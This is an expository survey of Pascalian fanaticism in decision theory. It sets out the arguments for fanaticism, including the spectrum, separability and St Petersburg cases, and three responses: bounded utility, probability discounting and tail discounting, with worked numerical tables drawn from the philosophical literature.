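# Avoiding Pascalian fanaticism by bounded utility, probability discounting or stochastic dominance

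## What fanaticism is and why it is hard to avoid

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Each option is treated as a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The best-known way to rank prospects is by expected value, the sum of the values of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one charity will surely save one life, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, the expected values are 1 life and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so someone who maximizes expected value gives to the second charity.

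Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, extends this example by lowering the chance and raising the number of lives in proportion, so that the expected value stays at 10. A charity with one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 people still has a higher expected value than a charity that is certain to save one, although a donor who picks it will almost certainly let one person die without saving anyone else. In such a choice, the sure good is called a safe bet, and the tiny chance of an enormous good is called a long shot.

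Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that one must prefer that chance of winning it to the sure good. A matching view about losses is that one must accept a serious sure loss to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible one. Anti-fanaticism is the opposite view, that rationality requires giving sufficiently small probabilities only limited weight, whatever the stakes. Permissivists hold that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences.

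Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper "Pascal's Mugging" shows how fanaticism exposes a person to exploitation. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for his victim's wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. The victim is nearly sure that this is a lie. If the wallet is worth ten happy days to him, and he gives the promise one chance in a quadrillion of being true, then a promise of 100 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 100 days. That is ten times the value of the wallet, so an expected-value maximizer hands the wallet over. If the victim puts the odds lower, the mugger can promise more, so the victim is safe only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

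The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, in which the prize for believing in God is infinite. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a modern counterpart in which a donor can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Infinite prizes raise their own difficulties, because under expected value any chance of one outweighs every finite good, and halving that chance does not reduce its value. Fanaticism, like the rest of this report, concerns prizes that are vast but finite.

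Replacing expected value with expected utility does not by itself avoid fanaticism. Many decision theorists prefer this looser rule, which takes the same sum over an agent's utilities, numbers that rise with value but need not rise in proportion to it. Consider a cautious donor whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. She prefers saving one life for sure to a 1% chance of saving 1,000, since 0.01 × 31.6 is only about 0.32. But if the prize exceeds 10,000 lives, she prefers the long shot. Her caution means that the prize must be larger before she takes the long shot, but only an upper bound on her utility would rule it out however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the same is true of risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's theory on which a cautious agent gives extra weight to a prospect's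 worse outcomes. The long shot's prize still has some positive weight, so a large enough utility can make up for the agent's caution.

Most people who encounter fanaticism find it absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they give no positive reason to accept it. Its defenders still need arguments that do not take expected value for granted, and they have two main ones.

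### The spectrum argument

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Almost anyone would accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After ten trades, the ticket gives ten billion years with a probability of 99%. After 693 trades, the chance has fallen to one half. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is below one in 10^21, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

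The argument has two premises. Non-timidity is the claim that there is some slight cut in the probability of a good outcome that a large enough improvement in the outcome always makes up for. Transitivity is the claim that A must be better than C whenever it is better than B and B is better than C. Non-timidity makes each ticket better than the one before, given a large enough prize, and transitivity makes the last better than the first. The tenfold increase and the cut of 0.1% are only illustrations. Whatever size of cut a person will tolerate, enough cuts in a row bring the probability below any positive number. The argument therefore leads to fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than the first ticket if the outcome is good enough.

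Someone who keeps transitivity and rejects fanaticism must therefore be timid, which means refusing some very slight drop in probability however much better the outcome becomes. This may seem acceptable when the outcomes are years of life, since a person might tire of living, so Beckstead and Thomas give an example with lives saved. A mechanism has a 10% chance of being triggered, and if triggered it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new version that saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each revision almost certainly multiplies the number saved by ten, and at worst it saves one fewer person. After 1,000 revisions, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. Anyone who prefers the original to this final version has to object to one of the revisions,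 and it is hard to see which.

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats the spectrum argument as a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Suppose that some probabilities are small enough to neglect and that the boundary is vague. Then a slight cut in probability is worth accepting unless it turns a non-negligible chance into a negligible one, and no single cut will ever seem to do that. This explains well why every trade looks good even though the whole series looks terrible. It gives less help to the dying person, who must still refuse some particular ticket without a good reason for refusing that one rather than the next. Barrett thinks this is a minor drawback, given how much worse fanaticism is.

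### The argument from separability

A second argument does not assume non-timidity. Its first premise is the principle of stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one life or two. According to the principle, a dominating prospect is better, and two prospects with the same chances of the same values are equally good. Even theorists who reject expected utility usually accept this principle. The second premise is separability, the principle that the ranking of one's options should not depend on things one's choice cannot affect.

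Together these principles yield fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives a short proof, and an example with small numbers shows how it works. One option, Safe, gives one happy life for sure. The other, Risky, gives four with probability 0.28 and otherwise none. Neither dominates the other, because Safe is more likely to give at least one life and Risky is more likely to give four. The example also includes a distant planet that nobody here can influence. It contains no lives in the state where Risky pays off, and one, two or three lives in three other states, each with probability 0.24.

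| | State 1 (0.28) | State 2 (0.24) | State 3 (0.24) | State 4 (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both totals range from one life to four, but with different chances:

| Chance of a total of | Safe plus planet | Risky plus planet |
|---|---|---|
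| at least 1 life | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| at least 2 lives | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| at least 3 lives | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| at least 4 lives | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Risky dominates Safe when the planet is included, so it is better. Separability implies that the planet cannot affect the ranking, so Risky is also better without it.

A 28% chance is not small, but the same method works for any probability *p*. Divide the remaining probability, 1 − *p*, among *n* states, with *n* large enough that each is less likely than *p*. Let the planet hold 1, 2, 3, up to *n* lives in those states, and let Risky's prize be *n* + 1 lives. The same comparison then favors Risky. For a chance of one in a million, a million extra states are enough, and the prize is 1,000,001 lives. If the sure good is larger than one life, the numbers of lives in the table grow in proportion.

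In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies fanaticism faces a problem long raised against average utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the highest average welfare. Average utilitarianism makes the choice to have a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. To see the problem for those who deny fanaticism, compare a high chance of a vast good today with a far smaller chance of a small good. The first option is plainly better. Now suppose that, whichever option we choose, a small good also occurred in ancient Egypt in just those states where the first option pays off. Counting the whole of history, the choice is now between some chance of a vast good and a very slightly higher chance of a small one. A timid person at some point prefers the slightly higher chance of the small good, and so must sometimes reverse an obvious verdict about the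 present because of what may have happened thousands of years ago. Beckstead and Thomas had made the same point using a distant galaxy. The argument gives a reason to accept non-timidity beyond its intuitive appeal.

### St Petersburg gambles

The premises of the argument from separability cannot both be true in general. The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected value is infinite.

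Russell, applying a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, compares this game with a trimmed one that pays one life fewer each time: 1, 3, 7 and so on. The full game dominates the trimmed one. By separability, two full games, one here and one on a distant planet, must therefore be better than two trimmed games. But this fails if an extra coin flip links the trimmed games. If the coin lands heads, the trimmed game here pays 1 life and the distant one pays twice the full game's result, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap roles. Each trimmed game still has the right chances of paying 1, 3, 7 and so on.

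| Extra coin, and flip on which heads first comes | H, 1 | H, 2 | H, 3 | T, 1 | T, 2 | T, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed game here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Trimmed game far away | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two trimmed games | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two full games | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The bottom two rows match in every state, no matter how long the table is. Two full games are therefore both better than two trimmed games and exactly as good as them, which is a contradiction. Both fanatics and their opponents face this contradiction, provided that lives add up without limit and count the same wherever they are.

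Fanatics can defend a weaker version of separability. The example of Safe and Risky involves only finitely many outcomes, and separability restricted to such cases is consistent with stochastic dominance. But the reason for believing separability was that faraway events are irrelevant, and this applies equally to events with infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell leaves open whether the restricted principle is true. Wilkinson prefers to restrict separability to cases where the unaffected events are probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how one turned out gives no information about the other. The planet in the example does not meet this condition, because it is empty exactly when Risky succeeds. Wilkinson therefore needs a different background, with infinitely many possible values spread widely, and uses Christian Tarsney's proof that enough uncertainty of this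 kind makes the long shot stochastically dominate.

No one has shown the new argument to be inconsistent, but the same reasoning supports almost every verdict of expected value theory, including those about ordinary gambles. It will therefore not persuade anybody who thinks that some aversion to risk is reasonable. Barrett adds that independence may seldom hold in practice. Unknown facts about physics or human nature could affect both ancient lives and the results of a present choice, and wherever they do, the restricted principle no longer makes Egypt irrelevant to the decision.

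Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs found that a fanatic must rank some St Petersburg game above every one of its possible payoffs. This result does not depend on expected value. Fanaticism guarantees a series of prizes in which a ½^*n* chance of the *n*th prize is always better than the previous prize for certain, so a fanatic prefers a coin game with those prizes to any one of them. This preference exposes the fanatic to a money pump, a series of offers by which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for what it could have had free.

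Kosonen gives a simple example. A fanatic holds a ticket for an improved game that pays one life more than the standard game at every stage. Once the coin has landed, the ticket is worth some finite number of lives, and the fanatic will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the standard game. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 beforehand to rule out the swap, since the improved game dominates the standard one. The fanatic could have kept the improved ticket for free by declining every offer. Before the result is known, the fanatic prefers the improved game, but afterwards prefers a fresh standard game, whatever the result is. This violates a principle that Russell calls reflection: if one option is not better than another under each possible answer to a question, it is not better while the answer is unknown. Stochastic dominance and reflection together rule out fanaticism. It is less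 clear how much this should worry a fanatic because, as Kosonen notes, it is debatable whether failures in infinite cases discredit a principle in finite ones.

### What a moderate has to give up

Barrett concludes that the arguments for fanaticism do not defeat the common-sense view. He argues that the problems they raise affect either every view or only some of the moderate alternatives. He suggests that moderates can keep the central idea of separability by ranking options by the difference they make to what would have happened anyway, and ignoring tiny chances of making an enormous difference. The distant planet then no longer affects the comparison, but moderates must also give up the verdict that Risky plus planet beats Safe plus planet, and with it stochastic dominance. Barrett admits that people who ignore small probabilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, but holds that the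 fanatic's are worse because the fanatic would pay any finite sum to swap. The two are closer than he allows, because a fanatic loses money only when someone can offer a game with unlimited prizes, whereas Barrett's own example of a pump against moderates needs just two boxes and a few cash payoffs.

Russell is less sure of the outcome and thinks every consistent position is strange, but his results limit the options. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up non-timidity or transitivity. They must also give up at least one of stochastic dominance, separability for prospects with finitely many outcomes, or the assumption that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Someone who bounds utility gives up non-timidity and either separability or the assumption about making up losses. Someone who ignores small probabilities gives up non-timidity and either separability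 or stochastic dominance. Someone who requires only that people avoid dominated options gives up non-timidity, separability and the idea that any two prospects can be compared.

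## Putting a ceiling and a floor on utility

A bounded utility function never rises above some ceiling or falls below some floor, even if the value of outcomes has no limit. A better outcome must always get a higher utility, but the increases can shrink so fast that their total never reaches the ceiling. For *n* lives saved, one such function is *u*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000). Saving a million people has a utility of 0.5, saving a billion has about 0.999, and no number of lives has a utility of 1. Someone with this function can still agree that saving two billion people is twice as good as saving one billion. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) interprets such shrinking increases as caution about risk, which is compatible with caring about each additional good as much as the last.

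A ceiling and a floor limit how much a small probability can matter, because a probability *p* of any prize adds at most *p* times the distance between them to expected utility. With the function above, saving 1,000 people for sure has a utility of about 0.000999, so it is better than any prize with a probability below about 0.0999%. The table shows how large a prize must be, in lives saved, to be better than saving 1,000 for sure.

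| Chance of the prize | Needed to maximize expected value | Needed with the bounded function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 100,000 | more than about 111,000 |
| 0.1% | more than 1 million | more than 1 billion |
| 0.09% | more than about 1.1 million | no number is enough |

### The case for bounds

Bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory, because standard sets of axioms for expected utility imply it. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains why, using the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. One of these, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. If utility had no ceiling, some version of the St Petersburg game would have infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, would too, and so would be better than Y, which violates continuity. The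 argument assumes that the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If they cover only finite gambles, they are consistent with unbounded utility.

With a ceiling, no gamble can be better than all of its possible outcomes, because its expected utility is an average of their utilities. Under the function above, the St Petersburg game with lives as prizes has an expected utility of about 0.0000194, so it is better than saving 19 people for sure and worse than saving 20. The fanatic's money pump no longer works, because it depends on a game that is better than every payoff it can give. The agent also keeps the rest of expected utility theory, including transitivity and stochastic dominance.

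Some theorists think the intuition against fanaticism is reason enough to bound utility. Tarsney (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Aumann noted that someone with unbounded utility would trade a long, happy and useful life for a gamble that offers one chance in 10^100 of some greater prize, and death otherwise. He found this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility".

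In 2026 Tarsney developed the problem with St Petersburg gambles into an argument for anti-fanaticism about choices between a sure good and a long shot. If the money pump shows that fanatical preferences are irrational, then for any rational agent there is some safe bet and some small probability at which she does not prefer the long shot, however large its prize. Suppose that rationality also requires completeness, so that she must prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. She must then regard the safe bet as at least as good as every long shot with that probability. By stochastic dominance, she must strictly prefer it to any long shot with a slightly lower probability.

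Tarsney doubts one premise of the argument, completeness, because he thinks an agent may have no preference between some safe bets and some long shots. He also notes that fanatics can reply that perhaps no rational agent can avoid every money pump involving infinitely many outcomes. Bounded utility is therefore one way to satisfy the requirements he defends, but the argument makes it compulsory only if completeness holds.

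### Timidity, recklessness and the height of the ceiling

A ceiling on utility makes an agent timid when outcomes are already close to it. Under the function above, saving a billion people for sure has a utility of 0.999001, while a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number has an expected utility below 0.999. The agent would therefore refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of saving no one, even if the gamble would otherwise save a trillion times as many people.

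Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same caution affects gambles that involve no small probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people survive. One option saves a trillion people on heads and one person on tails. The other saves 10^80 people on heads and nobody on tails. The first has an expected utility of exactly 0.5 and the second slightly less, so the agent gives up an even chance of saving vastly more people for an even chance of saving one person.

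Near the floor, the agent becomes reckless. If *n* deaths have a utility of −*n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), she prefers a 99.9% chance of 10^80 deaths to a billion deaths for sure, because the gamble has a one in a thousand chance that nobody dies. Beckstead and Thomas give another example, in which the agent chooses between two bets on a coin toss. In the first, ten billion people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. In the second, 10^80 people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has two enjoyable days on tails. If the suffering of ten billion people is already close enough to the floor, she prefers the second bet, because the extra enjoyable day outweighs all the additional suffering. They regard recklessness as worse than timidity, since risk seeking generally seems less reasonable than risk aversion, and few people think that additional suffering matters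 less when there is already more of it.

A defender of bounds can raise the ceiling until such cases are far from any real decision, but a higher ceiling brings back verdicts that look fanatical. Suppose we replace the million in the function with a constant *K*. The agent then refuses to risk a 0.1% chance of failure once she can save 999*K* people for sure. She also refuses to trade 1,000 sure lives for any long shot with a probability below 1,000/(1,000 + *K*). To postpone the timidity until about a quadrillion lives are at stake, *K* must be about a trillion, and she will then accept some long shots at odds of nearly one in a billion. If *K* is 10^30, she will accept some at odds of nearly one in 10^27.

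The axioms do not determine *K*. A defender can reply that a utility function describes one agent's attitude to risk, and that attitudes may differ as tastes do. This makes the choice of *K* less arbitrary, but it also means that requiring only a ceiling rules out very little in practice. As Kosonen notes, an agent with bounded utility would still pay Pascal's mugger something for a tiny chance of getting near the ceiling. She would pay only a limited amount for one offer, but perhaps an unlimited total if the mugger keeps coming back.

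### Prospects that are worse for everyone

Bounds also conflict with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for some, it is better overall. Kosonen shows that a bounded view violates this principle when combined with an additive theory of value, such as total utilitarianism, on which the value of the world is the sum of everyone's well-being.

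In one example of this, two million people are in danger, in two groups of one million. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving everybody. A second plan has a 40% chance of saving only the first group, a 40% chance of saving only the second, and a 20% chance of saving nobody.

| | Each person's chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.33 |
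| Second plan | 40% | 800,000 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

The bounded function favors the second plan, although that plan is worse for each of the two million people. The second million lives add less utility than the first, so the agent prefers to save the groups in different states. Such conflicts can arise wherever utility is not proportional to total well-being. Utility with a ceiling cannot stay proportional to total well-being, because the total can grow without limit as the number of people grows, even if there is a limit to how good any single life can be.

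Kosonen relates the problem to John Harsanyi's theorem that if individuals and society both maximize expected utility, and society follows Ex Ante Pareto, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Someone who puts a ceiling on the utility of total well-being has to reject this conclusion, and therefore one of the premises. Kosonen does not count this as a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, because doing so also violates Ex Ante Pareto.

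Tarsney (2026) presents an argument for fanaticism from a related principle, Anteriority. Under Anteriority, two prospects rank equally if they give each possible person the same chances of each kind of life, including the chance of never existing. Suppose the sure good is 1,000 happy lives. Imagine a million groups, each of 1,001 possible people, and a fair lottery with a million tickets. In one prospect, the winning ticket determines which group exists, so every outcome contains 1,001 happy lives, which is better than 1,000. In the other, all the groups exist if ticket number one wins, and otherwise nobody does.

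Each possible person has one chance in a million of a happy life under either prospect, so Anteriority ranks them equally. The first prospect is better than the sure good, so by transitivity the second is too, even though it offers only one chance in a million of about a billion happy lives. Using more tickets gives the same result for any smaller probability. Besides Anteriority and transitivity, the argument needs only two premises, that adding enough happy people can make any outcome better than any other, and that one prospect is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better than all the other's. Anyone who bounds utility and accepts these two premises must reject Anteriority.

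Tarsney also found that the argument's premises contradict one another when a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes and adding enough miserable people can likewise make any outcome worse than any other. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and each flip has its own group of people, with 1 in the first group, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each group exists only if the game reaches its flip. Its members are happy if that flip lands heads and equally miserable if it lands tails.

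| Flip on which heads first comes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | happy | miserable | miserable | miserable |
| Group of 2 | absent | happy | miserable | miserable |
| Group of 4 | absent | absent | happy | miserable |
| Group of 8 | absent | absent | absent | happy |
| Happy minus miserable lives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping happiness and misery throughout leaves each person as likely to be happy as before, since the first heads is as likely to come on a given flip as after it. Anteriority therefore ranks the two prospects equally. But the original prospect always contains one more happy life than miserable lives, and the swapped one always contains one fewer, so the original must be better.

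A fanatic can restrict Anteriority to finite cases, where no contradiction arises. Tarsney prefers to reject it, because he doubts there is any morally important fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another. He supports rejecting it with a case in which a black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. The first design will work only if the universe is vast and full of other civilizations, and the second only if it is small and otherwise empty. The two possibilities are equally likely. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer the second design, because it makes it very likely that civilization survives somewhere, although each person's chances are the same either way.

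This example will not persuade everyone, because it makes the choice of spacecraft depend on distant civilizations that nobody can affect, and defenders of separability find that dependence absurd. The contradiction also doesn't undermine the example of the two rescue plans, which involves only four possible outcomes. But it does weaken the general case for judging prospects one person at a time, because that approach and an equally natural way of judging whole outcomes cannot both hold in every case.

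### Uncertainty about whether value has bounds

Even someone who accepts a ceiling may be unsure of it. Baker examines this problem for William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's theory of moral uncertainty, which treats rival moral theories like possible states of the world. Each moral theory assigns every option a "choiceworthiness", the strength of the moral reasons for it, and one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. A bound within one moral theory does not solve the problem, because if an agent gives any credence to unbounded total utilitarianism, its enormous stakes can dominate the calculation.

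Baker illustrates this with a moderate moral theory and a fanatical one. The agent's credence in the fanatical theory is one in 100,000. The moderate theory gives the first option a choiceworthiness of 10 and the second 5, while the fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. The first option's expected choiceworthiness is about 10 and the second's is about 15, so the agent must follow a theory she is almost certain is false.

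The obvious remedy is to apply a ceiling after combining the theories' scales. Baker uses the function 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which rises almost in proportion to *x* at first and then levels off at 100. The first option now scores about 9.97 and the second about 5, so fanaticism disappears. But timidity returns when the stakes are large. Suppose the agent has 49% credence in a moral theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% credence in a second theory on which the other option is better by 10,000. The function turns both numbers into almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory despite the tenfold difference in stakes.

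Baker also worries that the agent should be uncertain whether to use a ceiling here, and where to set it. If the agent weighs the bounded rule against the unbounded one by how much is at stake according to each, the unbounded one can dominate again. This result depends on handling doubts about decision rules by the same kind of stakes-weighted calculation, so it does not show that any credence in unbounded value makes a person fanatical. A defender of bounds can deny that what is rational depends on such doubts, an option Baker leaves open, but then needs a reason to take uncertainty about morality into account while ignoring uncertainty about rationality.

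### How much of anti-fanaticism bounds can satisfy

Bounded utility satisfies the intuition that a sure good can be better than a tiny chance of any prize, however large. Tarsney argues that the intuition against fanaticism covers more than this. Real decisions are seldom between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and one vote raises it slightly. Work to prevent human extinction likewise changes a risk that was already between zero and one. The safe alternative, such as giving cash to poor families, improves the world however things turn out.

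He therefore defines General Anti-Fanaticism. It requires that there be some improvement and some small probability such that making the improvement in every outcome is better than moving that much probability, or less, from any outcome to any other. The size of the difference between those two outcomes must not matter. Tarsney proves that this conflicts with three assumptions:

- For any outcome, there is a better one and a worse one.
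- If one outcome is better than another, a rational agent prefers getting it for sure to getting the other for sure. Tarsney calls this minimal dominance.
- Strict preferences never form a circle, in which an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This is acyclicity.

A version of his proof with three equally likely states shows the conflict. The numbers are units of improvement, where one unit might be 1,000 lives saved.

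| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state and takes four away in one of them. General Anti-Fanaticism requires the agent to prefer the first trade if a third counts as a small probability. From a baseline of 0, 4 and 4, adding one unit in every state gives 1, 5 and 5, the result of the first trade. Moving a third of the probability from 0 to 4 instead gives 4, 4 and 4, the starting position. The agent must prefer the sure improvement, and the same reasoning applies to the later trades. But the trades leave her with three units for certain instead of four, and minimal dominance requires her to prefer the start, so her preferences are cyclic. For an agent who disregards shifts of one in a million, the table needs a million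 states and a million trades, starting with 1,000,001 units in every state and ending with 1,000,000.

The assumption about better and worse outcomes guarantees that each extra unit is an improvement. It does not require unbounded utility, since each improvement can add less utility than the last. An agent with bounded utility who always gives better outcomes higher utility satisfies all three assumptions, and so cannot be anti-fanatical in the general sense.

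Tarsney's example is human extinction. Suppose the world will contain a billion good lives with probability 0.999999 and none otherwise, and apply the function *u* to this total. Adding 1,000 good lives in both outcomes raises expected utility by about 0.000000002, because utility is almost certain to be near its ceiling anyway. Cutting the risk of an empty world by one in 100 million raises it by about 0.00000001, five times as much. The agent prefers the tiny cut in risk, although it adds only 10 lives in expectation and the alternative adds 1,000. Here she is more willing to act on a tiny probability than someone who maximizes expected value.

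Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case about the past. Suppose people live in a utopia, and their records show that earlier history was also excellent. A modest benefit to everyone alive may then count for less than a benefit to a few people that arrives only if the records are fraudulent, which is unlikely. This is because, if the records are accurate, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds little utility.

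An expected-utility maximizer could satisfy nearly all of General Anti-Fanaticism by assigning the same maximum utility to every outcome at least as good as, say, a trillion long, happy lives. Tarsney finds this implausible because it violates minimal dominance. The agent would be indifferent between a trillion happy lives and two trillion, even with no risk involved.

The remaining option is to accept circular preferences, which Tarsney considers a serious drawback but does not rule out entirely. Someone who ignores shifts in probability below one in 10^15 need not have any circle of preferences shorter than 10^15 steps, so a money pump against her would have to include at least that many possible choices in sequence.

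## Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent whose utility has no ceiling can still avoid fanaticism by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, a policy called probability discounting. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", and that someone would have to work out how small a probability must be to be neglected. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. With that threshold, only the first 13 flips of the St Petersburg game count, because the chance that heads first comes on the 14th is one in 16,384. Each of the 13 adds one life to the expected value, so the game is worth about 13 lives.

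### Permission and requirement

Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that a rational agent need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He reasons that decision theory guides action, and no practical rule demands infinite precision. A carpenter cutting a board one meter long succeeds if the length is within some tolerance. Similarly, Smith thinks every decision has some probability threshold above zero, and the agent can ignore outcomes less likely than that and still choose rationally.

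One can object that tolerance normally covers errors that make little difference. Leaving out a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of $100 barely changes a prospect's expected utility, but leaving out the same chance of a vast good may change it completely. Smith also permits agents to ignore small probabilities without requiring it, and he lets the threshold vary between decisions. As Kosonen notes, when a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, an agent may set the threshold below all their probabilities and ignore nothing. Smith's principle therefore allows people to be fanatics as well as to refuse long shots.

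Bradley Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He holds that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities at stake, because people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. He stresses that each of us lives only once. Nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion chances to average out, so the common defense of maximizing expected utility, that gains and losses average out over many gambles, doesn't apply to them. Monton's own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, between the chances of a fair coin landing tails 50 and 51 times in a row. He thinks other people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

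### Discounting outcomes, states or tails

The simplest version of the policy is to drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then maximize expected utility. This fails when a prospect has many different outcomes. Suppose a lottery has ten million equally likely prizes of $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $10 million. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores every prize and has nothing left to evaluate, although the ticket is sure to pay something. Lowering the threshold would help here, but not in every case. In Kosonen's example, a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a board, and each point has a different utility. The chance of hitting any particular point is zero, which is below any positive threshold.

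Discounting outcomes also makes a tiny chance of $1 million no better than no chance. The agent can fix this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that the agent will still make mistakes when there is no tie. In this example the threshold is 3%, and the improved ticket is the same as the plain one except that it pays more in the second state.

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
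|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Improved ticket | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

With the plain ticket, the agent ignores the 1% chance of $100, and the chance of $10 becomes 50/99, so she values the ticket at $5.05. With the improved ticket, she ignores the 2% chance of $100, and the chance of $10 becomes 49/98, so she values the ticket at $5.00. She therefore prefers the plain ticket, although the improved one is never worse and sometimes better.

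She could instead ignore improbable states of the world, so that she leaves out the same possibilities for both tickets. She must then decide how finely to divide the states. A natural rule separates two possibilities only if at least one option has different results in them. Kosonen shows that this rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2%.

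| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so she counts it and prefers A, which is worth $20. When she compares B with C, number 1 is a state by itself, so she ignores it and prefers B. When she compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so she ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 where A pays nothing.

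If she divides the states by looking at all three options together, she chooses B. But if C is withdrawn, she switches to A, even though she was not going to choose C. If she compares each option only with getting nothing, she avoids circular preferences but again prefers the plain ticket to the improved one.

Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas describe as a cleaned-up form of Smith's and Monton's view, avoids these faults. The agent lists a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and takes the expected utility of what remains. If two prospects tie, she compares their full expected utilities. In the lottery with ten million prizes, she drops the ten smallest and the ten largest, and values the ticket at about $5 million. The two tickets in the first table tie after the cuts, so she prefers the improved one. Her preferences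 also cannot be cyclic, because each prospect gets a value that does not depend on the alternatives. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a similar rule on which the agent keeps the extreme outcomes but treats them as no better or worse than the outcomes at the cuts.

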